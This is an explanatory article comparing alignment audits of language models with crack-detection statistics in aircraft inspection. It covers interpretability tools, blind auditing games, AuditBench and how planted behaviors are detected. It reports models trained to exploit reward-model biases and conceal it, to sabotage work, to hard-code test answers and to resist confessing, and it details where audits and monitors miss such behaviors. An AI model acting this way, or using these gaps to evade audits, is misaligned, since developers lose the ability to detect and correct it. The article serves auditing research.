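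A sparse autoencoder can also lack a direction for the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the program scoring its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a direction for chocolate in recipes, but the auditors' reports cited no direction for the idea of exploiting biases.

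### Turning activations into words

In its last step, a model multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent concepts differently.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference:

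lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The matrix J measures how much each entry of the final activation changes in response to a small change in each entry of h. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over 1,000 prompts, for the current token and all later ones. The function norm rescales the result, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. If J left h unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

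In one test, a user told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 about taking Tylenol and said that the pain was gone. Before the model began to reply, the top words in the lens included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg. The basic lens gives only single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Using a few words at a time, Gurnee and colleagues could never express more than 10% of the variation in activations through the lens.

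Anyone using the lens as a detector also has to choose which words count as a detection, and each word list is in effect a different instrument setting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried several lists for detecting that a model had recognized a test, including a minimal list in three sizes.

### Turning activations into sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that other researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v into the oracle's own computation at a placeholder token, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. At that token they replace the oracle's activation h with

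h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Researchers trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting nearby text. They can then ask an oracle about things nobody labeled in training, such as a secret word.

An oracle can answer correctly without detecting the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10%.

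A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One language model turns the activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for a small squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, because the texts were nonsense without this step. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in activations.

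Natural language autoencoders are rewarded for descriptions that help reconstruct an activation, and a description can do that without being true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one autoencoder named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model had to pick out the true description of an activation. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 56 to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions containing one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they used it only at the end.

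Both tools also discard the overall strength of the signal, which a crack inspector would want to know. The oracle formula divides v by its own length, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise scale every activation to the same length. Only the direction remains, as if an ultrasonic instrument showed the shape of an echo but not its height.

An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how much of a conversation auditors can read with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript when they looked for signs that a model knew it was being tested. In one test, they found less awareness than the model openly expressed in its replies, apparently because the sample missed the few places where it appeared. If 50 tokens in a 5,000-token reply show signs of this awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60% of the time.

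### Comparing and changing activations

Fine-tuning can introduce a hidden behavior, and auditors who have the earlier model can look for what changed. In model diffing, they give both models the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other. If the earlier model in the invented example gives (2.0, 1.0, 0), the difference is (0, 0, −1), which is exactly the direction labeled "employers and job titles".

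The difference can be the input to another tool. Karvonen and colleagues gave these differences to an oracle, which could identify that a model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice even when the prompt had nothing to do with money. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines diffing with an autoencoder. The method will usually miss a behavior that the earlier model already had, because the subtraction removes whatever the two models share.

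Steering changes the activation and observes the output:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. Sheshadri and colleagues computed v by subtracting activations for dishonest replies from activations for honest ones. Their tool added the result at every token in layer 40 and showed the auditor the normal and steered replies side by side. In the invented example, subtracting the employer direction from h leaves (2.0, 1.0, 0). If the model then criticizes the weak essay, the direction probably helped cause the flattery.

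Steering can therefore test cause and effect, which reading activations cannot do. But strong enough steering can also disrupt a sound model, so researchers need a comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared one steering vector with a random one. In another experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

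### No law yet links a behavior to its trace

A radiographer who knows a crack's depth, width and angle can calculate its contrast before anyone makes a specimen. The individual steps in a neural network are known even more exactly, since anyone with the weights can compute every activation for a given input. But an auditor can't work out from a description of a behavior, such as "flatters Anthropic researchers", which direction to measure, in which layer, at which token, or how strong the signal will be.

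Researchers choose which layer to inspect by trial, because they have no formula for it like the one eddy-current inspectors use to choose a frequency. Bazzani and Mossing used an autoencoder trained on layer 24 to inspect models that each kept a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", activations from an earlier layer revealed the word more reliably. In the bias-exploiting model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the hidden objective with an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle, but not with one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through.

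The tools also don't usually connect a feature of the prompt to the behavior it causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which a small change to a prompt altered a model's behavior. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 replies, but renaming two variables reduced this to one in 30. When a change did alter the behavior, the autoencoder's texts almost always mentioned both the changed feature and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

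Auditors can calculate some parts of the problem. To save money, they can average activations over many tokens before reading them. A trace at one token out of 64 shrinks to 1/64 of its strength in the average, while a trace at all 64 keeps its full strength. Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. Averaging hid the secret words, which showed mainly at the start of a reply, but helped reveal invented facts, whose traces extended over whole passages. Auditors can predict a miss this way only if they already know how widely the trace is spread. Until someone can predict that spread from the behavior, auditors have to measure detection rates by experiment, and they have little basis for applying a rate to a new kind of behavior or model.

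### The interpreter is part of the instrument

A probe gives a number, but most other tools return words or sentences that someone has to interpret. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. An experienced reader can partly allow for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, trust broad themes more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than isolated ones.

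Another language model often reads the tool's output. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, one model discarded tokens at which the active directions had no common theme. A second model, the investigator, read the remaining labels, prompted the suspect model and wrote ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A third checked whether any guess was right. Evidence could be lost when investigators underused a tool, treated noise as a signal, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis.

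A detection rate would therefore describe the whole chain, including both the tool and the interpreter. Suppose a tool's output contains usable evidence for 80% of behaviors, and the interpreter recognizes that evidence 60% of the time. The chain then finds 48% of behaviors. With the same tool and an interpreter who recognizes the evidence 90% of the time, the chain finds 72%.

A detection rate can still be meaningful, because crack inspection also depends on human judgment, and POD trials measure inspectors together with their instruments. Auditors could run the same kind of trial on model organisms. They could also keep an exact copy of a language-model interpreter and run it on thousands of cases, which no one can do with a human inspector. If they switched to a newer version or rewrote its instructions, they would have to repeat the trial, as crack inspectors do after changing a setting.

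Such a trial would also have to measure the interpreter's false calls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each autoencoder text showed awareness of a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the model flagged any of its 50 texts. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of texts, and its errors were independent, it would flag 39% of transcripts with no awareness in them. On 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, it flagged two, both conversations about designing tests.

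## How often have audits found behaviors planted in neural networks?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whole audits, meaning the tools and whoever interprets them. They plant a behavior in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behavior is, and record whether the auditors find it. In AuditBench, the most systematic of these trials, the success rate was 22% with one white-box tool and 58% with the best black-box tool. These are real detection rates, but they are based on only a few distinct behaviors, and most of the trials left out models with no planted behavior.

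### Four teams and one model

In early 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game on the model trained to exploit supposed biases in the program scoring its answers. They planted this objective in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. First they trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all such scoring programs supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

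Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the game does not show that white-box tools decided the outcome. Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors could solve the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not. The successful autoencoder may have worked partly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the secret.

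The result also depends on what counts as finding the behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a copy of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Their adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, trained on hundreds of altered models, that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviors. Over 100 questions, the copy described 16 of the 52 behaviors (31%) with the adapter and two without it. None of its answers stated that it was trying to please the scoring program, so the adapter found nothing by the standard of the original game.

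### Auditors that can start afresh

A human team can play such a game only once, because it then knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described language-model agents that can repeat an audit from the same starting point as often as researchers like. One agent investigated the model from the Marks game using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, and it tended to stick to an early idea.

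Anthropic then ran many of these agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Four independent runs would do as well if somebody recognized every success, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43%. Either the agents tended to miss the objective for the same reasons, or the combining step lost some correct findings.

Another reason for caution about the 42% is that Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, and it warns that the result may not be representative. For the same reason, crack trials exclude inspectors who have come to recognize the specimens.

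Another agent built a test for a behavior that a researcher described to it. In 88% of runs, the test could tell models with the planted behavior from models without it. Yet another agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. The 88% and the 13% come from different models, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that testing for a behavior someone has described is easier than thinking of it.

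In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Marks game to test a natural-language autoencoder trained only on general text. Agents with this tool could find the objective without access to the invented documents. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a software vendor's article, reports a success rate of 12 to 15%, compared with less than 3% without the tool. The tool was not fully independent of the documents, however, because the autoencoder began as a copy of the target model and its weights already held traces of them.

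### AuditBench

All of these results except the 88% and the 7 of 10 concern one hidden objective. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 14 behaviors. Besides favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, they include inventing citations about AI safety, quietly promoting Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing peppier as a conversation goes on.

The team planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways. Some models learned from demonstrations, in which an assistant showed the behavior in conversation. Others learned from documents, such as invented reports that a model called PRISM-4 had the behavior. The team then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The milder method trained a model to imitate conversations from which the team had removed every admission. The stronger method also showed the model the confessions, marked as answers to avoid. Using every combination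 of planting and concealment methods for each behavior produced 56 models.

The concealment worked against direct questions. Without the concealment, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of Sheshadri and colleagues' test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. With its stronger version, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

A language-model investigator then audited every model 16 times with each of 12 tools and 16 times with chat alone. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's guesses, at most ten, matched the planted behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts for the target. It succeeded in 22.3% of runs with honesty steering, a white-box tool that pushes activations toward those of honest replies.

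The type of training affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. For these hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An overall rate such as 58.0% depends on how many models of each kind the team chose to make.

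In the team's first version of the stronger concealment, about 11% of the training examples mistakenly used a user's message as the text to imitate, instead of the assistant's reply. Models trained on this data would finish an answer and then write the user's next message, which happened in a fifth of the audit transcripts that the team scanned. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Success with chat alone had been about 37% before the correction, so the fault seems to have made little difference overall. Accidents of this kind can still spoil a trial, like the etching that made cracks visible in NASA's specimens.

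### Why good tools didn't help the investigator

The team also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained useful evidence. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the audits, partly because the investigator underused them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue a piece of raw text, it never did. A version of this tool that automatically generated many such texts reliably exposed some behaviors in models trained on documents. With the plain version, the investigator found those behaviors in only about 15% of runs.

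Other tools misled the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often claimed to have faults that they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations from a standard set of test scenarios. Investigators that read the summaries sent the target only about a third as many prompts of their own as investigators that could only chat with it, and half of those that read the summaries used their prompts to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

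Even with good evidence, the investigator did not always guess correctly. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. In these models, a sparse autoencoder found active directions labeled as input and output formats for programming contests. The investigator saw these labels but asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. For the model that grew more enthusiastic, summaries described the change explicitly, but the investigator mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

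The sparse autoencoder clearly helped with one model, which had learned to argue against AI regulation whenever someone discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw labels about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes, and two black-box tools reached 15.

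Having the target write the user's side of a conversation helped expose its favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, which no white-box tool helped to find. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it invented users who said they worked there. The investigator then tried different employers and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

The investigator in all these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A stronger model might use the same evidence better, especially where the investigator failed at choosing questions or forming a hypothesis, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with one. Shenoy and colleagues used the same investigator with their adapter and reported 59% success, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. Their figures differ from those for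 the corrected models, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the 58.0%. All these rates are for particular tools used by a weak investigator, and they probably understate what an auditor could now do with those tools.

### The audits as detection trials

Turning a success rate into a POD with a confidence bound requires counting the flaws, and the Marks game had one. If each team had only a 25% chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is near 25%. That bound applies only to other teams examining this model and can't be extended to a different hidden objective, just as testing four inspectors on one crack doesn't measure how well they would find others.

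AuditBench's success rates are much less certain than they look. Each tool had 896 runs, and if these were independent trials, the lower confidence bound for a 58.0% success rate would be about 55%. But the 16 runs on each model all inspect the same flaw, and four models share each behavior. For a claim about new behaviors, the sample size is therefore closer to 14, the number of different behaviors tested.

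If the investigator had found eight of the behaviors in every run and the other six in none, it would have succeeded in 57% of runs, nearly the same as the real figure, but the lower bound for new behaviors of this sort would be about 33%. The real results lie between this case and one in which all 14 behaviors are equally hard to find. Chat alone reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appear in nearly every reply, but it often missed behaviors with a narrow trigger.

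The table gives the lower bound for several results, assuming that the trials behind each result are independent and have the same POD. The saboteurs row refers to a blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues, described below.

| Result | Successes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Marks game, counting teams | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| Saboteurs found by a person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Anthropic's conversation agent | 7 of 10 | 39% |
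| Hypothetical: every AuditBench behavior | 14 of 14 | 81% |
| The standard crack test | 29 of 29 | 90% |

Even a perfect score on AuditBench would therefore not meet the 90/95 standard, which requires at least 29 distinct behaviors. The bounds also assume that the planted behaviors are a representative sample of those auditors want to find. Researchers chose the behaviors, so the bounds account for chance variation in the trial but not for an unrepresentative selection.

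Detection rates also look higher when an audit counts as successful if any one of several runs finds the problem. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer encoded harmful requests. A procedure based on their adapter identified the problem in 57.8% of all runs, but it did so at least once in five runs for seven of the nine models, or 78%. The higher figure would help an auditor only if they could tell which of the five reports was right.

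### Alarms from sound models

AuditBench has no false-call rate because its audit results come only from the 56 altered models. The team measured how strongly the original Llama model showed each of the 14 behaviors, but the audit results do not include that model. It would have been a useful control, because an investigator that listed flattery among its ten guesses for every model would score a hit on every flattery model without detecting anything. The team did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so some guesses may also have correctly described behavior that nobody planted.

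Allowing the investigator ten guesses per run makes its results harder to judge. If it always makes ten, and exactly one is right in each successful run, only about 6% of its guesses with the best tool are right. That may be more tolerable than in engine inspection, where one alarm may be enough to retire a disk, because an auditor can check many guesses with a few prompts each. To test for favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, for instance, the auditor can submit the same essay under two employers' names. A guess about a model's motives, or one that doesn't say what triggers the behavior, takes much more work to check.

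The introspection adapter shows why the controls matter. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, especially on the original model, where many of the behaviors the adapter reported came from its own training examples. These false positives don't lower the adapter's 59% success rate on AuditBench, which counts only hits.

One blind audit did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher with two hours to judge the results classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models, which had also raised some red flags.

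The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage by the other two as well, but its overall summaries and average scores left this evidence out. The researcher recovered it and identified the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. AuditBench found the same gap between evidence and conclusion.

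Two benign models are far too few to estimate a false-call rate, however. With no false alarms in two trials, the true rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to examine 59 benign models without a false alarm.

Even a small false-call rate matters because most models, like most aircraft parts, may not have the flaw being looked for. If 1% of models have the behavior, an audit with a POD of 90% and a false-call rate of 5% raises nine true alarms and about 50 false ones per 1,000 models, so only 15% of its alarms are true. The table shows how this percentage changes when the POD stays at 90%.

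| Models with the behavior | False-call rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 60%, as in the saboteur audit | 5% | 96% |

At a prevalence of 1%, even a perfect POD would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%. Reducing false calls helps far more. Because this share rises with prevalence, a trial made up mostly of altered models will make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in routine use. In AuditBench, every model has a planted behavior, so an alarm on a sound model is impossible.

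Nobody knows the real prevalence, and it depends on the behavior. A developer who audits one new model can't look up how many similar models are secretly disloyal, but the calculation shows what prevalence the developer would have to assume before acting on an alarm. In the first case, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of the behavior from 1% to about 0.1%, so most of the developer's confidence would come from the assumption that the behavior was rare to begin with.

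### Two expectations from 2025

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the eventual goal of interpretability to a brain scan. This checkup would have a high chance of revealing many kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was encouraged by the Marks game, in which some of the winning teams had used interpretability tools.

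Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to this line of argument the following month. He disputed the common view, which he had once held, that only white-box tools can be trusted because a deceptive AI can fake its answers but not its internal computation. He argued that people who reason this way hold black-box methods to a standard that white-box methods don't meet either. Current white-box tools capture only part of what a model computes, and researchers have no independent record of the truth to check them against. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, since an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He expected neither approach to become highly reliable for systems much smarter than people without a major breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers. He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defense among several.

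Nanda suggested, loosely, that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Auditors would have to find 2,995 distinct behaviors without a miss to demonstrate a POD that high with 95% confidence. Amodei's standard of "most" is much less demanding. Finding 11 of AuditBench's 14 behaviors would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, a POD above 50% for planted behaviors of that kind.

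So far the results support Nanda's view of the tools, though they can't show whether his forecast is right. AuditBench's white-box tools did worse than its best black-box tools, which were not reliable themselves. The introspection adapter, which needs a model's weights, has since outperformed both, but it raises many false alarms. One reader of Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong was surprised that training models to withstand questioning had hurt the white-box tools about as much as the black-box ones, and saw this as meaningful evidence against using white-box tools for audits. Another agreed but thought it counted mainly against the present tools, since researchers have tried only a small part of the possible white-box methods.

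Nanda's case for using several layers depends on the layers missing different things. If one tool finds 58% of behaviors, another finds 44%, and their misses are independent, the two together find 76%. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that misses are independent, because the tools tended to fail on the same models. The team published results for each tool on all 56 models, so anyone can count the models that every tool missed.

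## Do artificial test flaws give the same detection rate as natural ones?

Researchers planted the behaviors in these audits, so the detection rates apply to natural behaviors only if a tool finds both kinds about equally often. Crack inspectors have the same problem because real fatigue cracks of known size are scarce, and test pieces often contain machined notches instead. A notch usually gives a stronger signal than a crack of the same size, so engineers know that tests on notches tend to overstate the detection rate, and they have a method for correcting it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether planted behaviors are easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

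### Why a notch is usually easier to find

Machinists can make notches by electrical discharge machining, in which sparks between an electrode and the metal erode a narrow slot. According to the U.S. Air Force manual, these slots can be as narrow as 0.08 mm, which is still far wider than most cracks. *Generation of POD curves in the absence of service-induced cracked components*, a study of aircraft engine inspection, gives a minimum width of about 0.3 mm. It also notes that POD usually depends on all of a crack's dimensions, so a notch of the right length can still be a poor substitute.

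A notch is wider than a fatigue crack, so its faces never touch. The rough faces of a fatigue crack meet in places and let some ultrasound through, which weakens the echo. Eddy currents can also cross at these points, so a tight crack disturbs them less than a notch does.

Stress left in the metal can also press a crack shut. When a heavy load permanently stretches the metal around a hole, the surrounding metal springs back as the load comes off and squeezes the stretched part. A crack in that region closes but stays the same length.

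Notches are usually easier to find than cracks, but not always. A smooth notch tilted away from an ultrasonic probe may return almost no echo, while a rough crack at the same angle scatters a little of the sound back.

Harding, Hugo and Bowles describe how this problem affected the F-111 in *Model-Assisted POD for Ultrasonic Detection of Cracks at Fastener Holes*. A wing had failed in a fatigue test after a crack grew from a fastener hole that nobody had been inspecting. Australia's air force, by then the only one flying the aircraft, limited how long the wings could fly until it had an inspection for such cracks. It chose an automated ultrasonic scan and needed an a90/95 to set the interval between inspections.

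The researchers cut more than 100 notches into fastener holes in two wings, and four technicians looked for them. The preliminary results depended heavily on where the notch was:

| Position of the notch | a90 | a90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the hole | 0.5 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Middle of the bore | 1.7 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Near the top of the bore | 3.3 mm | Not achieved |

In laboratory specimens, fatigue cracks at the corner of a hole gave weaker echoes than notches of the same length, and the echoes covered a smaller area of the scan. Harding and colleagues had no a90 for cracks at this stage, but we can illustrate the effect of a weaker echo with the signal model used earlier to calculate POD, where a90 was 1.50 mm. Suppose the flaws in that trial were notches, and cracks of every size give half as strong a signal. For cracks, the constant β₀ is then lower by ln 2, and a90 is higher by a factor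 of 2^(1/β₁), or 1.78, which makes it 2.67 mm. The POD for a 1.5 mm crack is only about 15%, compared with 90% for a notch of that size.

Cracks also vary more than notches do, and Harding and colleagues examined this variation too. If the scatter τ in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.45 because some cracks are tighter than others, a90 increases further, to 3.1 mm.

The team measured echoes while pulling and compressing the specimens and concluded that crack closure was a significant factor. They also scanned a crack both dry and with fuel in it, since a crack in a wing that serves as a fuel tank can be in either state.

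Growing real fatigue cracks in the specimens avoids some of these errors. The U.S. Air Force manual notes that these specimens respond like cracks but are expensive and hard to make to a chosen size, and recommends them for critical applications that justify the cost. They may still differ from cracks that formed in service. *NDT comparisons of in-service cracks, manufactured cracks and EDM notches* (2007) compares results from earlier POD studies with those for cracks found by taking apart a retired passenger aircraft, and reports similarities and differences in the signals.

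### Correcting notch results for real cracks

A full trial with real cracks in real F-111 wings was not feasible. In general, a POD trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Thompson, Brasche and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Model-Assisted Probability of Detection*. Harding and colleagues therefore planned to combine three cheaper sets of measurements: notches in the wing, notches in simple laboratory specimens, and cracks in similar specimens. The correction, called a transfer function, works like this:

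signal of a crack in the wing = signal of a notch in the wing × (signal of a crack in the laboratory / signal of a notch in the laboratory)

Suppose a 2 mm notch gives a signal of 80 units in the laboratory and a 2 mm crack gives 40. If a 2 mm notch in the wing gives 60, the expected signal from a 2 mm crack in the wing is 30. Engineers repeat this for other sizes and calculate POD from the corrected signals. They also have to correct the scatter in the signals, which may differ between cracks and notches.

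The method assumes that the ratio of crack signal to notch signal is the same in the wing as in the laboratory. This is plausible if the wing differs by, say, having a thicker skin that weakens every echo by the same fraction. It is less plausible for crack closure, because stress around a fastener in the wing may press the crack more tightly shut than in the laboratory specimen. The true signal might then be 15 units, half the calculated value.

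Engineers can also calculate the ratio from a physical model of the inspection. Thompson and colleagues mention a program on metal for aircraft engines that treated its ultrasonic models as accurate to within 3 decibels, a factor of 1.4 in signal strength. In the example with half-strength signals, an error of that size would put the a90 for cracks anywhere from 2.0 to 3.6 mm. Running the model more times can make the statistical margin arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce this error.

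For the F-111, Harding and Hugo's *Overview of DSTO work in POD Modelling and Statistical Analysis Methods* (2007) added data from field trials and modeled how technicians recognize a crack in a scan. *An Eddy Current Case Study using NASA's Transfer Function* describes NASA's more limited use of notches. Engineers cut notches in a welded flight component and in simpler specimens, then used the signals to work out which flaw size in a flat panel would represent the critical flaw size in the component. They grew real fatigue cracks of that size in flat panels for the detection test, so the notches corrected only for the shape of the part.

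A transfer function also needs testing. The MAPOD Working Group, founded in 2004 by the US Air Force's research laboratory with the FAA and NASA, set out to do this. Its draft plan, *Demonstration of Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Methods* (2006), called for a conventional POD study alongside the new methods. Thompson and colleagues show excellent agreement between predicted and measured POD curves for flat-bottomed holes in an engine disk. These holes are also artificial flaws, so the agreement supports the modeling in general but doesn't test the step from notches to cracks.

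### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behavior in a finished language model by fine-tuning it on examples that concern little else. This method, called narrow fine-tuning, can leave traces unrelated to when the behavior appears.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 33 altered models. They gave each model and its original version the same 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and averaged the differences over all the passages. They then translated these average differences into words and used them to steer the altered model while it answered ordinary questions.

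The differences revealed the subject of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with a "cozy cat coffee". A language-model agent that saw such results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that didn't see the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The gap was proportionally wider for details, where the first agent earned high grades for 30% of the models and the second for 1%. As in AuditBench, there were far fewer distinct behaviors than models, with only 12 behaviors across the 33 models.

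Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by always favoring baking-related text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the average difference with the original model's values. The altered models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. A tool that detects this constant bias may be detecting a side effect of how the flaw was planted.

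Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces, and adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 training documents was enough to make a significant difference. When the team added 40,000, the agents on average could no longer identify even the general subject. But in one model the extra text also weakened the planted belief, so the fainter trace might partly reflect a weaker behavior.

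Cloud and Slocum (2025) had already warned about this problem in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Slocum had planted false facts in models to create tests for auditors, but the models sometimes brought up these facts in barely related conversations, which made the tests too easy. Cloud and Slocum also say such models might not be entirely unrealistic, because companies' own training after pretraining is probably much narrower than pretraining itself, and a model that schemes against its developers might carry traces of scheming even when it isn't doing so. One reader suggested that every known training method except pretraining on web text is narrow in this sense.

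### The same behavior, planted seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily it can be detected. They used three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about cake baking, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

The researchers planted each behavior in seven ways. Some models learned from demonstrations, some from documents that mentioned the behavior indirectly, and some from pairs of answers in which the one showing the behavior was marked as better. The researchers used each of these three methods with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they took a model whose original training data are public, added the behavior to the data for one training stage, and reran that stage. This last method comes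 closest to how a developer might introduce a behavior by accident.

The team adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all of them showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the rate for the model made by the seventh method. The models rarely showed the behavior when the topic did not call for it. The researchers also checked that an investigator would learn little from reading ordinary replies, and excluded one group of submarine models that failed this check.

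Detection still varied widely. The team then trained fresh models on replies from the altered ones, a process called distillation. These "students" had a different base model from their "teachers" but learned to show the behavior at a similar rate. An activation oracle, the tool that answers questions about activations, was much less useful on them:

| How the model acquired the behavior | Share of tests in which the investigator identified it |
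|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, by changing the original training data | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |
| From any teacher, average | 16.3% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave a trace because its data are written in an unnatural style. In distillation, a student model is trained only on its teacher's replies, which resemble the teacher's normal writing apart from the planted behavior. Making a difficult test this way therefore takes little effort, although nobody has shown that students resemble models whose behaviors arose naturally.

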